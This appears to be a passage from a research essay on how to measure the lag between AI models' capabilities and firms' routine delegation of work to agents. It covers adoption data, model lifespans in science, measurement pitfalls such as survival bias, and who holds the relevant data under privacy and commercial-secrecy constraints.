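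Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026), based on data from the software monitoring company's customers, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% adoption in its first month. Yet in March 2026, adoption of its predecessor was still 19%, and adoption of GPT-4o, then almost two years old, was 22%. Firms evidently add new models faster than they drop old ones. Inertia could explain this, but an old model may also be adequate for a simple job. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which also found old and new versions in use side by side, notes that proving inertia would require data matched to release dates or records of when customers switch.

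Scientists' use of a language model now peaks much sooner after its release. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting only papers that used a model in their research. Use peaked 4.0 years after release for models from 2019 and 1.5 years after for those from 2023. This may not reflect faster adoption, because use of each model would also peak sooner if successors arrived sooner, even if scientists took just as long to try it.

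Researchers could measure the lag directly by choosing specific jobs, such as matching a month's invoices to payments, and recording two dates for each. The first is when an agent first did the job reliably on firms' own cases, and the second is when a tenth of the firms with that job routinely gave it to an agent. Griliches used a similar threshold when he dated the arrival of hybrid corn in an area from when it reached 10% of the acreage.

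Recent capabilities can make this lag look shorter than it is. Suppose half of all new capabilities take one year to reach routine use and the other half take three. By January 2027, all the capabilities from January 2024 are in use, with an average lag of two years. Only the faster half of those from January 2025 are in use, with an average lag of one year. The lag seems to have halved, although the true average is still two years. Trišović's estimates have a similar problem because they leave out models whose use was still rising, but the trend held when the analysis included only models that had reached a minimum age. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, avoids this error by including capabilities that are not yet in routine use.

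The table sets out what researchers should expect to see over several generations of models.

| Outcome | Time from first reliable success to routine use | Age of models in use | Length of tasks firms delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability pulls ahead | Longer for newer capabilities | Rising | Grows more slowly than the best models' time horizons |
| Deployment catches up | Shorter for newer capabilities | Falling | Grows faster than time horizons |
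| Both grow with a steady lag | About the same for old and new capabilities | Steady | Grows as fast as time horizons, a fixed number of months behind |

The columns may disagree for a year or two after capability suddenly speeds up. The age of models is the weakest evidence of the three, because it doesn't show what firms use the models for. The length of delegated tasks is more informative if time horizons are measured at the reliability firms require.

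The timing of changes in delegation would also help settle the dispute between Amodei and Patel. If firms start delegating a job within weeks of a new model's release, earlier models probably weren't capable enough to do it. Trust, approvals and learning probably matter more if delegation rises steadily between releases. In Claude Code, the longest stretches of work grew smoothly across releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models weren't the only cause.

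### Who holds the data

No single organisation has all of this information. AI companies know which model handled a request and how many tokens it used, but often not what the customer did with the answer. Toolmakers see only the requests that reach their tools, and cloud companies see mainly how much computing power a customer uses. Employers know which work they have handed over to agents, but may not have recorded it.

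Privacy limits what these organisations can keep or share. Some business customers pay for services that don't log their requests, and an agent's log can record much of what its user does. Chan and colleagues suggest giving outsiders only totals, with statistical noise added where needed to protect individuals. Young would report only on groups above a minimum size. Either approach would let a company publish its agents' running hours each quarter, broken down by model. Estimating the difficulty of the work is more intrusive, because a person or a model has to read the tasks. Anthropic has Claude classify them, but for privacy reasons its staff can't check the underlying data by hand.

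Commercial secrecy may be harder to overcome, since competitors and investors could use even totals to infer how well a product is selling. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem with measures of how far AI has automated AI research. A company that publishes these measures when others don't may help its rivals or attract regulators' attention, so the researchers suggest joint industry commitments or agreements arranged by governments. For agents, a statistical agency could collect figures from every large provider in confidence and publish only the combined total, though it would have to avoid double-counting jobs that use two companies' models.

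The Census Bureau could measure the lag without any of these companies' records by asking firms, in the same words each time, whether an agent routinely does a few named jobs. It would have to follow firms for longer, because each business currently answers once every 12 weeks for only a year.
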